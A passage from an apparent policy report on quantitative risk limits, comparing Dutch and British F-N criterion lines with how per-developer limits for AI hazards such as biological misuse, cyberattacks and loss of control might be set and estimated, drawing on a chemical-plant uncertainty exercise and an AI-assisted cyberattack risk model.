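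Vrijling and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, proposed starting from the other end, with a total for the whole country. They added the expected number of deaths per year from an activity, E, to a multiple of its standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the number varies from year to year. The condition is

E + kσ ≤ 100β

Here k represents aversion to large accidents and is usually 3. The policy factor β is lower for risks that people do not choose and gain little from.

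The line for one site follows from the number of sites, A. Rare disasters make σ much larger than E, so E can be ignored. If a site has an accident with frequency F that kills N people, its standard deviation is about N√F, and for A independent sites it is N√(AF). Setting 3N√(AF) equal to 100β gives

F = (100β / 3√A)² / N²

With 1,000 sites and β = 0.03, this is F = 0.001/N², the official Dutch line. The slope of −2 comes from the standard deviation. If the number of sites doubled, the line for each site would be half as high, and the national total would still meet the same condition.

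This makes the total explicit, but a site that met its limit last year could exceed it this year because other companies had built new ones. If the government instead fixed the number of sites in advance, it would have to guess the right number. HSE gave up on a maximum number of reactors for this reason. Equal shares are also wasteful for sites, as they are for accidents, because a small fuel depot would get the same allowance as a refinery.

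### Evans and Verlander's objection

Even if a regulator settles the boundary and the number of sites, the criterion line itself still has a problem. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that such lines are inconsistent and can give unreasonable conclusions.

Their objection begins with what a line measures. An installation's curve fails if it is above the line at any point, so the verdict depends only on the worst point. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, express this as the largest ratio of the curve to the line:

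v = the maximum, over all N, of F(N) / C(N)

where C(N) is the line. An installation passes if v is 1 or less. For the invented works, v is 1.26, from the point at 60 deaths. The ratios at all other numbers of deaths have no effect on the result.

The table compares the works with a hypothetical rival that can have four different accidents.

| Accident at the rival works | Frequency per year | Expected deaths per year | F(N) | Limit (0.01/N) |
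|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0071 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 50 deaths | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0050 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 deaths | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0081 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 deaths | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0090 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 0.0292 | | |

A regulator using the line to choose between the rival and the invented works would choose the rival. The rival passes because it stays just below the line everywhere, with a v of 0.95, while the works fails. Yet the rival has 41% more expected deaths per year (0.0292 against 0.0207) and can kill 1,000 people at once, ten times as many as the works can.

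The charge of inconsistency is about combining installations. Evans and Verlander hold that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should be just tolerable when compared with the sum of their limits. Evans and Høj show that a limit line can break this rule. They take the line C(N) = 1/N, one system that kills 10 people once in ten years, and another that kills 100 people once in a hundred years. Each lies exactly on the line. Together they have a frequency of 0.11 for 10 or more deaths and 0.01 for 100 or more, and the combined limit is 2/N. The ratios are 0.11 / 0.2 = 0.55 and 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, so v is only 0.55, and the two systems together are at least 45% below the combined limit.

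Combining the systems can even turn a fail into a pass. If both accidents were 1.5 times as frequent, each system would fail on its own with a v of 1.5, but together they would pass with 0.825. In the sale of the tanks at the invented works, two companies got two limits for what had been one site. Here the combined system gets the sum of both limits, so the verdict changes even though the total limit does not.

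Evans and Verlander proposed minimising the expected disutility, or average harm, of accidents. As with HSE's "detriment", the regulator weights each accident's frequency by how bad the accident is, so the harm from two systems is always the sum of the harm from each. Expected casualties, which the FAA limits, also add up in this way, but they give large accidents no extra weight.

### Aversion to disaster, and lines as guides

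People's special aversion to disasters, which might be a reason to reject expected deaths as the standard, would not explain the verdict on the two works, and the British line does not reflect it. If the harm of an accident rises with the square of the number killed, so that 100 deaths count a hundred times as much as 10, the rival's expected harm is about seven times that of the invented works. The invented works has the worse curve only from 11 to 60 deaths. To prefer the rival, a regulator would have to worry more about accidents of that size than about one that kills 1,000.

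Evans and Verlander's rule also allows for aversion to disaster, because a regulator can give large accidents a higher disutility. The weight is hard to choose, and *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a set of studies for HSE, gives reasons for caution. When members of the public judged as citizens which deaths to prevent first, they mainly considered the victims' age, who was to blame, and how long the victims suffered. They gave rail passengers clear priority over car drivers, but the drivers in the questions were always to blame for their accidents. After adjusting for blame, the researchers found that preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a death in a car. One of the studies, a literature review, suggested that the size of an accident may matter to people as citizens but be less central when they think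 of their own safety.

The more persuasive reply is that a line need not decide anything by itself. HSE calls its criteria guidelines, the Dutch line is an orientation value, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* states that a curve should "in principle" not exceed the limit line. Nicholls and Smith describe tolerability criteria as an aid to regulators and industry, and warn that an obsession with target numbers distracts companies from finding the best ways to reduce risk. A regulator who looks at the whole curve would notice the rival's accident with 1,000 deaths and could ask for more safety measures there, even though the curve is below the line.

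Letting officials overrule the line whenever the rest of the curve seems to justify it reduces the damage from an inconsistent criterion. But operators then cannot know in advance what they have to achieve, and a regulator under pressure has more room to approve a dangerous site. Koessler and colleagues accept a similar compromise for AI developers, recommending that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them.

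## What the limits would have to cover for an AI developer

A risk limit for a chemical works has a fairly clear scope. It covers what one company does inside its fence, the people who live or work nearby, a period of one year, and deaths from blast, fire or gas. None of this is clear for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the developer or its regulator would have to define the activity, the people at risk, the period and the deaths that count. They would also have to decide whether to count all the risk or only the part that AI adds. Each of these choices can change the result by a factor of ten or far more.

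### One model, one developer or the whole industry

HSE's limit covers the units that one company controls in one location. Developers provide AI services worldwide, so an AI model has no comparable location. Control by one company is a better criterion, but it doesn't settle every case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some companies both develop AI and sell it through their own platforms, while others adapt a model and reuse it in a different sector. It found little guidance on where to draw the boundary around such systems.

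Developers have the least control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that further training by other people, called fine-tuning, can weaken a model's safety protections. The developer cannot recall the copies. If its limit counted only the models it still controls, it could remove a dangerous model from its total by giving it away, much as the invented works could meet its limit by selling two tanks. The developer chose to release the model, so it seems fairer to count the copies.

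The limits can't make the developer responsible for everything that follows from a general-purpose technology. Koessler and colleagues think risk limits for developers make the most sense where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held accountable instead.

A limit for each model would be the easiest to apply, because developers decide on releases one model at a time. But a developer with four models would be allowed four limits' worth of risk, and it could get more by splitting a general model into specialised ones. A limit on the combined risk from all of a developer's models would prevent this. It should include models that only the developer's own staff use, because developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, with little outside scrutiny, according to *Open Problems*.

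The total can also be divided by component. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical framework for monitoring the risk of an AI system, gives the system a total "risk budget" and splits it among datasets, hardware and models, which helps engineers find the component that uses the most. The split does not distinguish a pandemic from a power cut, and it covers only one system.

### Four hazards and five developers

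Suppose a developer sets separate limits for four hazards: biological misuse, chemical misuse, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and cause harm on their own. For each hazard, the limit for events that kill 50 or more people is 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Four other developers have the same policy, and all five are exactly at their limits. These numbers are invented, and adding the frequencies assumes that the events are separate.

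| | 50 or more deaths, per year | Roughly once in | Compared with HSE's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | Half |
| One developer, four hazards | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,500 years | Twice |
| Five developers | 2 × 10⁻³ | 500 years | Ten times |

HSE's limit for a major industrial site is 1 in 5,000 per year. If a developer's hazards were each well below that limit but together came to twice the limit, checking them one at a time would not show that the developer exceeds it.

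A single limit on the developer's total risk would require it to halve that total. It could halve the risk from every hazard or, if chemical misuse is easy to prevent, make most of the reduction there. A single limit on the whole industry would be much harder to meet. If five developers split a limit of 1 in 5,000 equally, each would be allowed 4 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing that equally among the hazards leaves 1 × 10⁻⁵ for each, a tenth of what the invented policy allows. If a sixth developer entered the market, the other five would each lose a sixth of their share even if their own risks had not changed.

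A limit at 50 deaths also does little to restrict larger disasters, which matter more for AI than for most chemical works. The next table lists invented frequencies of larger events for the same developer and compares the total with the usual British line, F = 0.01/N.

| Deaths | Biological misuse | Chemical misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Total | British line | Total compared with line |
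|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 times |
| 10,000 or more | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 51 times |
| 1,000,000 or more | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 times |

If the developer eliminated chemical misuse and cyberattacks, its total frequency of events killing 50 or more people would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which meets HSE's limit, but the frequency of events killing a million or more would not change. A developer that used only this total might therefore spend its money on the wrong hazards. Expected deaths per year would be a better guide, because biological misuse and loss of control account for at least 30 of them in this example, and the other two hazards together account for fewer than 3.

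### The people at risk and the period

Nuclear regulators in the United States assess individual risk for people within 1 mile of a power station and societal risk for people within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need to cover the whole world, partly because a cyberattack can target any system connected to the internet.

This makes individual risk harder to define, because there is no map on which to draw risk contours. HSE normally constructs several hypothetical people for one hazard, including the person most exposed to it. For AI, one might be a patient on a ventilator in a city with a vulnerable power grid, and another a resident of a crowded city with poor hospitals. A worldwide average would hide the difference in their risks. But often nobody knows in advance which city an attacker would choose, and then the average may be the only figure available.

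The period is usually a year, but regulators adapt it to the activity. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour, and nuclear limits per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months could suit an AI developer's business cycle. They point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit that counted only harm in the first twelve months would miss the harm from such a weapon. For an open-weight model, the danger lasts as long as people keep copies.

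A limit for each release, like the FAA's limit for each rocket launch, would not cap the total risk per year. A limit over a model's whole life would count harm that happens long after release, but the developer would have to predict how long people will use the model.

Some risks don't fit a yearly rate. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) distinguishes risks that recur, such as an asteroid strike, from risks that come with a single event, such as the creation of a new kind of system. Loss of control may belong to the second kind. Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it starts running. The people alive in the first year would face the whole 1%, even though averaging it over a century gives 1 in 10,000 per year, which is HSE's upper limit for the public.

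### Which deaths count

A chemical spill is closely connected to the illness it causes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with AI, where the risk may be tied to a capability or a field of knowledge. A model's answer may lead to a death only if a criminal acts on it, has a laboratory to work in, and is not stopped by a police investigation.

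Koessler and colleagues start from a legal test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. Used alone, this test would include a huge number of cases where the model contributed only marginally, so they suggest that a limit could cover only first-order effects, meaning harm that comes directly from the development, deployment or use of AI. Harm to users and harm caused by malicious users would count, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not. They concede that the distinction can be unclear.

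An AI developer would have to drop two conventions used in industrial risk limits. The first is excluding sabotage, as Dutch calculations do, which would remove three of the four hazards in the example. The second is counting only deaths within two or three weeks of exposure, which would miss many victims. After a cyberattack on hospitals, some patients might die the same day because an ambulance had to turn back, and others a year later because a doctor missed a cancer. An engineered pandemic could cause nearly all its deaths after the first three weeks.

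The but-for test has a further problem when several models could have given the same help. If an attacker could choose among five equally capable models, removing any one of them would not have prevented the attack, so under the test, none of the five developers would be responsible.

### Total risk or added risk

A chemical plant creates all of the risk it poses, because without the plant there would be no chlorine to leak. Cyberattacks and attempts to make biological weapons would happen without AI. Many writers on AI therefore measure marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, but not where AI creates a new danger, such as loss of control. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than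 a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each scenario's risk without AI language models, using past frequencies, case studies and experts' comments, and then estimates how much the models add. Loss of control could not happen without AI, so all of its risk counts as added. A developer can add the two kinds of figure together, because both measure deaths that would not happen without AI. It cannot do so if it measures biological misuse against its competitors' models and loss of control against a world without AI.

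The next difficulty is assigning the added risk to a particular company. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures how much risk rises when all attackers make full use of AI, whoever built it. Suppose cyberattacks that kill 50 or more people would have a frequency of 10 × 10⁻⁴ per year without AI and 15 × 10⁻⁴ with it, so AI as a whole adds 5 × 10⁻⁴. If five developers sell equally useful models and attackers can easily switch between them, removing any one developer would not change the risk. Each could then report adding zero, although together they are responsible for a third of the attacks.

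Some developers allow this reasoning. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's policy lets the company justify deployment by marginal risk relative to competitors. Koessler and colleagues worry about a worse version, in which each company also counts the models it expects competitors to release and acts recklessly because it assumes the others will.

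*Open Problems* reports that developers use several other baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world and the company's own previous model. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the baseline moves with every release and the total risk rises without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk can grow to 2.6 times its original level over ten releases. European transport rules similarly require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But they allow no increase, and a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model often adds to those already in use.

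A comparison between an open-weight model and existing tools can quickly become outdated. A model that only repeats what cheap tools already offer adds little risk on the day of its release, but the risk can grow later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an example. If users can get round a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further.

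The alternative is a fixed baseline, such as the world without general-purpose AI, with the industry's added risk divided among developers, perhaps according to how much people use their models. This would prevent the drift and the zeros, but the baseline would become harder to estimate each year because fewer attacks would happen without any AI.

### What the limits allow for 8.2 billion people

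The industrial limits were meant for installations that usually threaten a few thousand people at most, or a city in the worst case. If a developer's hazards threaten everyone, the individual limits become far too loose and the societal lines far too strict.

If each of 8.2 billion people faced a risk of death at the Dutch limit of 1 in a million per year, the expected toll would be 8,200 deaths a year. At HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, it would be 820,000.

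A limit on individual risk would not prevent disasters either. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill a million people, who could be anywhere in the world. Each person's share of the risk would be so small that the attack could happen about once every 120 years before anyone's risk reached 1 in a million per year. An event that killed everyone would give each person a risk equal to the event's frequency, so the same limit would allow a 1 in a million chance of human extinction each year.

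The British line gives a very different answer. HSE said that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, so extending the line this far only illustrates the arithmetic:

F = 0.01 / (8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹² per year

That is once in about 820 billion years, some sixty times the age of the universe. The Dutch line gives

F = 0.001 / (8.2 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per year

For an event that kills 8.2 billion people, the two lines differ by a factor of 82 billion, and nobody could check whether a developer met the Dutch figure.

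The British result depends on how large an activity a single limit should cover. An AI developer that serves the whole world could argue that it should be allowed more risk than a fuel depot. If it received the combined allowance of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites, at 0.01 expected deaths per year each, it would be allowed 14 expected deaths per year, and its limit for extinction would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per year. That is 1,400 times looser than the limit based on a single site, but still only a 1 in 590 million chance per year.

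### Proposed limits on extinction

Physicists faced the question of acceptable catastrophic risk before AI developers did. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the safety claims for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider could produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists used the observed rate of supernovae to argue that the chance of this was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten-year life, and called this safe.

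Kent multiplied that figure by the world population of 6 billion to get up to 120 expected deaths. He thought that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected deaths was at least as bad. He stressed that 2 × 10⁻⁸ was an upper bound and that, if current physics is right, the true risk was zero. The group had also claimed that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. At the upper bound, running it that long would mean one expected catastrophe, or a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

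Kent based his acceptable level of risk on British radiation rules for nuclear waste sites, which he read as forbidding more than a 1 in a million chance per year of killing about five people, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year. Dividing this by 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for a catastrophe that kills everyone, and he wanted the risk to be well below this. He then counted future people. If 10 billion people at a time live for a hundred years each over the next billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times as many, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²².

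One objection is that the calculation ignores benefits, since an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. Kent accepted that this could justify taking a risk, but not calling it negligible. Another objection is that such strict limits would stop far too much. He replied that, with care, scientists could often lower their bounds on the risk a long way. He also acknowledged that counting future lives is controversial, because it is unclear who bears the loss if those people never exist.

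Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent was not persuaded, because a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, reportedly gave an older figure, saying he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the bomb, suggested to Kent through a colleague that Compton had invented the figure "off the top of his head".

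The computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in ten million per year. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he concludes that an acceptable chance of extinction from AI must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. This is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his meltdown limit, far less than the difference in deaths would suggest. He also says that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That fits a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, or a 10% chance of catastrophe spread over a century. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

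*Affirmative safety* (2024) gives 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for each of several categories, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which it says could lead to extinction. It stresses that the figures are only examples, but they show a problem with using the same limit for different hazards, since an attack on one country's security is treated the same as the possible end of humanity.

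Economists get a much looser result when they weigh the risk against growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a one-off risk of extinction at the moment of an AI takeover passes its welfare test only if it is below 0.28%. An ongoing risk that grows with consumption per person never passes. The model also implies that it would be worth giving up 87.5% of world consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

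The table compares these figures and adds the expected deaths that each would allow among 8.2 billion people.

| Basis | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare-economics model | 0.28%, once | 23 million |
| Illustrative limit for loss of control | 10⁻⁵ | 82,000 |
| Compton's figure | 3 × 10⁻⁶, once | 25,000 |
| Individual risk of 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ per year | 8,200 per year |
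| Russell's range | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year | 82 to 8 per year |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ per year | 8 per year |
| British line | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² per year | 0.01 per year |
| Radiation rule, people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per year |
| Radiation rule, including future people | 10⁻²² per year | 8 × 10⁻¹³ per year |
| Dutch line | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per year | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ per year |

The figures span about twenty powers of ten, so no developer could claim that its limit for extinction comes from established practice. Industrial regulators also disagree, though by less. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable frequencies for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year.

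HSE's 2001 document states that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. A regulator could treat extinction this way and prohibit any activity with a credible route to it, without choosing a numerical limit. But the argument would then be about what counts as credible, and settling it might require a probability.

At present, the choice among the stricter limits makes little practical difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 who answered this question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. These are opinions, not calculated frequencies, and the question set no time limit. Still, the median is 18 times the loosest figure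 in the table. Even spread evenly over a thousand years, it would be 5,000 times the top of Russell's range.

### Harms that do not reduce to deaths

The survey question also covered AI systems permanently taking control from humans without killing anyone, which the industrial calculations would count as zero because they count only deaths. They would also count as zero a cyberattack that empties bank accounts or a system that discriminates against millions of people.

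Koessler and colleagues see a common unit as one of the main advantages of risk limits, because a company could set the same limit for biological misuse and cyberattacks and divide its safety budget consistently. Besides deaths, they mention economic damage in dollars. The two can be converted on paper, but few people would accept the results as fair. At HSE's 2008 benchmark of about £1.65 million for preventing one death, a cyberattack that cost £16.5 billion and killed nobody would count the same as 10,000 deaths.

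HSE had no agreed weights even for the harms it dealt with, such as a child's death compared with an elderly person's, or the fear of irreversibly harming future generations.

*Open Problems* describes how the difficulty grows with AI, where the harms include manipulation, loss of trust and violations of rights as well as physical and economic harm. It reports that developers mostly judge each risk separately in their policies, and that their criteria for the overall risk are often missing or only implied. Established risk management has methods for combining risks, such as weighted sums, but few researchers have tested whether they work for advanced AI. Combining risks also loses information, and analysts can measure some risks much better than others.

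One established principle, "globally at least equivalent", allows a harmful risk if the operator has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. This would be dangerous for an AI developer to adopt, because it could use a reduction in fraud to justify a higher chance of a pandemic, provided that someone had decided how to weigh the two harms against each other.

Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". A developer could then add up the risks of all its hazards within each type. Deaths from biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control would count towards one limit, and financial losses from the same hazards would count towards another, so nobody would need to decide how many pounds equal a death. However, a developer could pass while being just below every limit, which was also a weakness of the FAA's three separate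 launch limits.

*Open Problems* does not settle whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable as a whole. The British framework already applies this rule to deaths, since a site that meets the societal limit can still fail because of the danger to one neighbour. The question is harder for rights, because a developer may have no estimate to compare with a limit and could easily treat a missing estimate as zero.

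## Whether the frequencies can be estimated for AI

A limit on how often an AI model may cause a disaster is useful only if someone can estimate how often it would. Chemical engineers have estimated accident frequencies for decades, but their results are much less certain than the limits make them look.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of ASSURANCE, a European exercise in which seven teams of specialists separately assessed the same ammonia plant between 1998 and 2001. The teams included HSE's major hazards unit, the Dutch research organisation TNO, and DNV, which now supplies the software that Dutch law prescribes.

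The plant was real, but its owners wanted it to stay anonymous, so the organisers disguised its surroundings. They also placed more people near the plant than lived there, so that differences between the results would show up. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia and ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, and ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline. All the teams received the same documents, visited once and could send questions. Each then calculated the risks with its own methods, data and software.

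The teams also assessed the same eleven accidents, such as the break of a particular pipe. One team counted how many safeguards would have to fail instead of estimating frequencies, so there were six sets of frequency estimates. The organisers later specified some assumptions and asked for new calculations. The table shows the highest estimated frequency divided by the lowest, before and after this change.

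| Accident | Each team's own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes had trivial causes. The teams had assumed between 10 and 900 metres of the 10-inch pipe, and one assumed it was in use for only 20 hours a year. Once every team used 10 metres and 8,000 hours, the estimates were within a factor of six of each other.

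Failure of the truck's unloading arm was harder to estimate. One team split this accident into four causes, including a truck that moves off while still connected. It found failure records for only one of them, so its result depended mostly on guesses about the other three. The other five teams were within a factor of 40 of each other. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread for the other accidents as mostly one or two powers of ten, but their table shows a factor of about 3,100 for the truck's tank, because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold in the second round.

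The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would travel. If a ship's tank broke in still weather, one team estimated that the ammonia could kill 1% of people at a distance of 65 metres, while two others estimated 10 kilometres. Nobody knew how much of the ammonia would dissolve in the river, and the teams' estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. They also defined "catastrophic rupture" of the big refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the whole tank vanished at once, others that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one that 40% of the roof failed.

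These differences led to different estimates of total risk. The contour for an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year had an average radius of 125 metres in one assessment and 1,310 metres in another. The radius for 1 in a million, the Dutch limit, ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. On the F-N curves, the number of deaths at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team.

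Some of this spread came from the exercise itself, since a team working for a real operator would have had more contact with the plant's staff. But the teams' choices about definitions, data and simplifications mattered at least as much as gaps in scientific knowledge. A single team's margin of error doesn't reliably show how large the spread is. In an earlier European exercise, each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between teams.

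### Why regulators still use the numbers

The teams agreed much better on the order of the accidents than on their frequencies. In the first round, all six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and four put failure of the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. An operator deciding where to spend money on safety mostly needs this order. All the teams that calculated societal risk also found that the plant, with its artificially dense population, was far above the Dutch line, so a regulator would have reached the same verdict from any of their results. For a plant near the line, the verdict could depend on which team the regulator hired.

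Ignoring frequency would not have removed the uncertainty. French planners at the time based safety zones on the distance at which gas could kill, however unlikely the release. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the teams' estimates of that distance ran from 570 to 3,800 metres, a wider range than their estimates for the 1-in-a-million contour.

Common rules help analysts agree much more closely, as the figures for the 10-inch pipe show, and the Dutch went furthest by prescribing both the frequencies and the software. But if a prescribed frequency is ten times too low, every analyst will get the same wrong answer. This matters less for comparing two sites or designs, because both estimates contain the same error, than for deciding whether a site's risk is really below the limit.

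The European Union still had faith in risk assessment when it funded ASSURANCE to study these uncertainties. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, calls the method a proven and "powerful tool" for controlling major accidents. AI developers could reasonably ask to be held to the same modest standard of accuracy as chemical companies.

### Splitting an AI harm into steps

The usual approach for AI resembles the event trees of industrial assessment. An analyst describes a path from an AI system to a harm, estimates the likelihood of each step, and multiplies the likelihoods. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call the path a scenario and argue that a risk model needs both scenarios and estimates. They found that most published work has only one of these, and that companies mainly publish measurements of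 what their models can do.

The most direct evidence for these estimates is a trial in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. But trials are expensive, can only test existing systems, and cannot include some of the people of concern, such as a hostile state's spies. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are cheaper, but someone still has to judge what a score means outside the test. Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps, as it does in industrial assessment.

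*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* combines benchmarks and expert judgement in nine models of cyberattacks, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to a state that steals weapons designs. All nine use the same formula:

Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers estimated each factor first without AI and then with all the attackers using it.

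### A model of ransomware attacks

The most thoroughly studied of the nine covers gangs of about ten criminals who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. Each gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data and encrypts its files. It then demands a ransom for unlocking the files and keeping the data secret.

Nobody has a list of such gangs, so the researchers started with a larger group and narrowed it down. They assumed that three big ransomware suppliers each had 150 criminal customers and five smaller ones each had 50, or 700 in total. They took about 200 of these to be gangs of the right kind. If 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, 80 remain. If 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, 32 remain, and if 29% of those get in through software flaws, about 10 remain.

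Changing one input, such as the second 40%, can greatly change the result of such a chain. Other sources found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, but they also counted attacks that only steal data. The researchers chose 40% because its source had the most directly usable number. With 90%, the model would have about 21 gangs instead of 10.

| | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
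|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Attempts per year | 75 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The last row multiplies the two above it. Both low estimates, or both high estimates, are unlikely to be right at once, so the true 90% range for the product is narrower than the one shown. Still, the number of attempts is very uncertain even before considering success rates, damage or AI.

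The researchers broke down the chance of a successful attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving through the network and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step it needs succeeds. The experts estimated the chance of each step assuming the previous one had worked. This accounts for some of the dependence between steps, since a gang skilled enough to get in is also more likely to get further.

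Small changes in the success rate of each step can greatly change the chance that a whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. If AI raises each step to 70%, the attack succeeds 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time, more than twice as often. An expert who estimated 70% for each step when the true rate was 60% would overestimate the attack's chance of success by the same factor.

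To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench contains exercises from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, an expert read the description of a benchmark task and estimated what the factor would be if criminals had an AI that could solve every task up to that difficulty. Ten factors with five tasks each came to 50 estimates, each with a best guess, lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence.

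The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine made their estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. A computer then repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The resulting distribution includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

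This took so much of the experts' time that the researchers did it only for the ransomware model. For the other eight, they had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. When it did the same for the ransomware model, its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors widened the gap, and in some cases the increase in total risk implied by the human estimates was more than ten times the increase implied by the simulated ones. The eight models that rely on simulated experts may therefore understate the risk.

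With the best AI of October 2025, estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for amateurs who send fraudulent emails. Estimated damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall was an artefact. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which removed the rare, very damaging outcomes and so lowered the average.

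### How wide the intervals are

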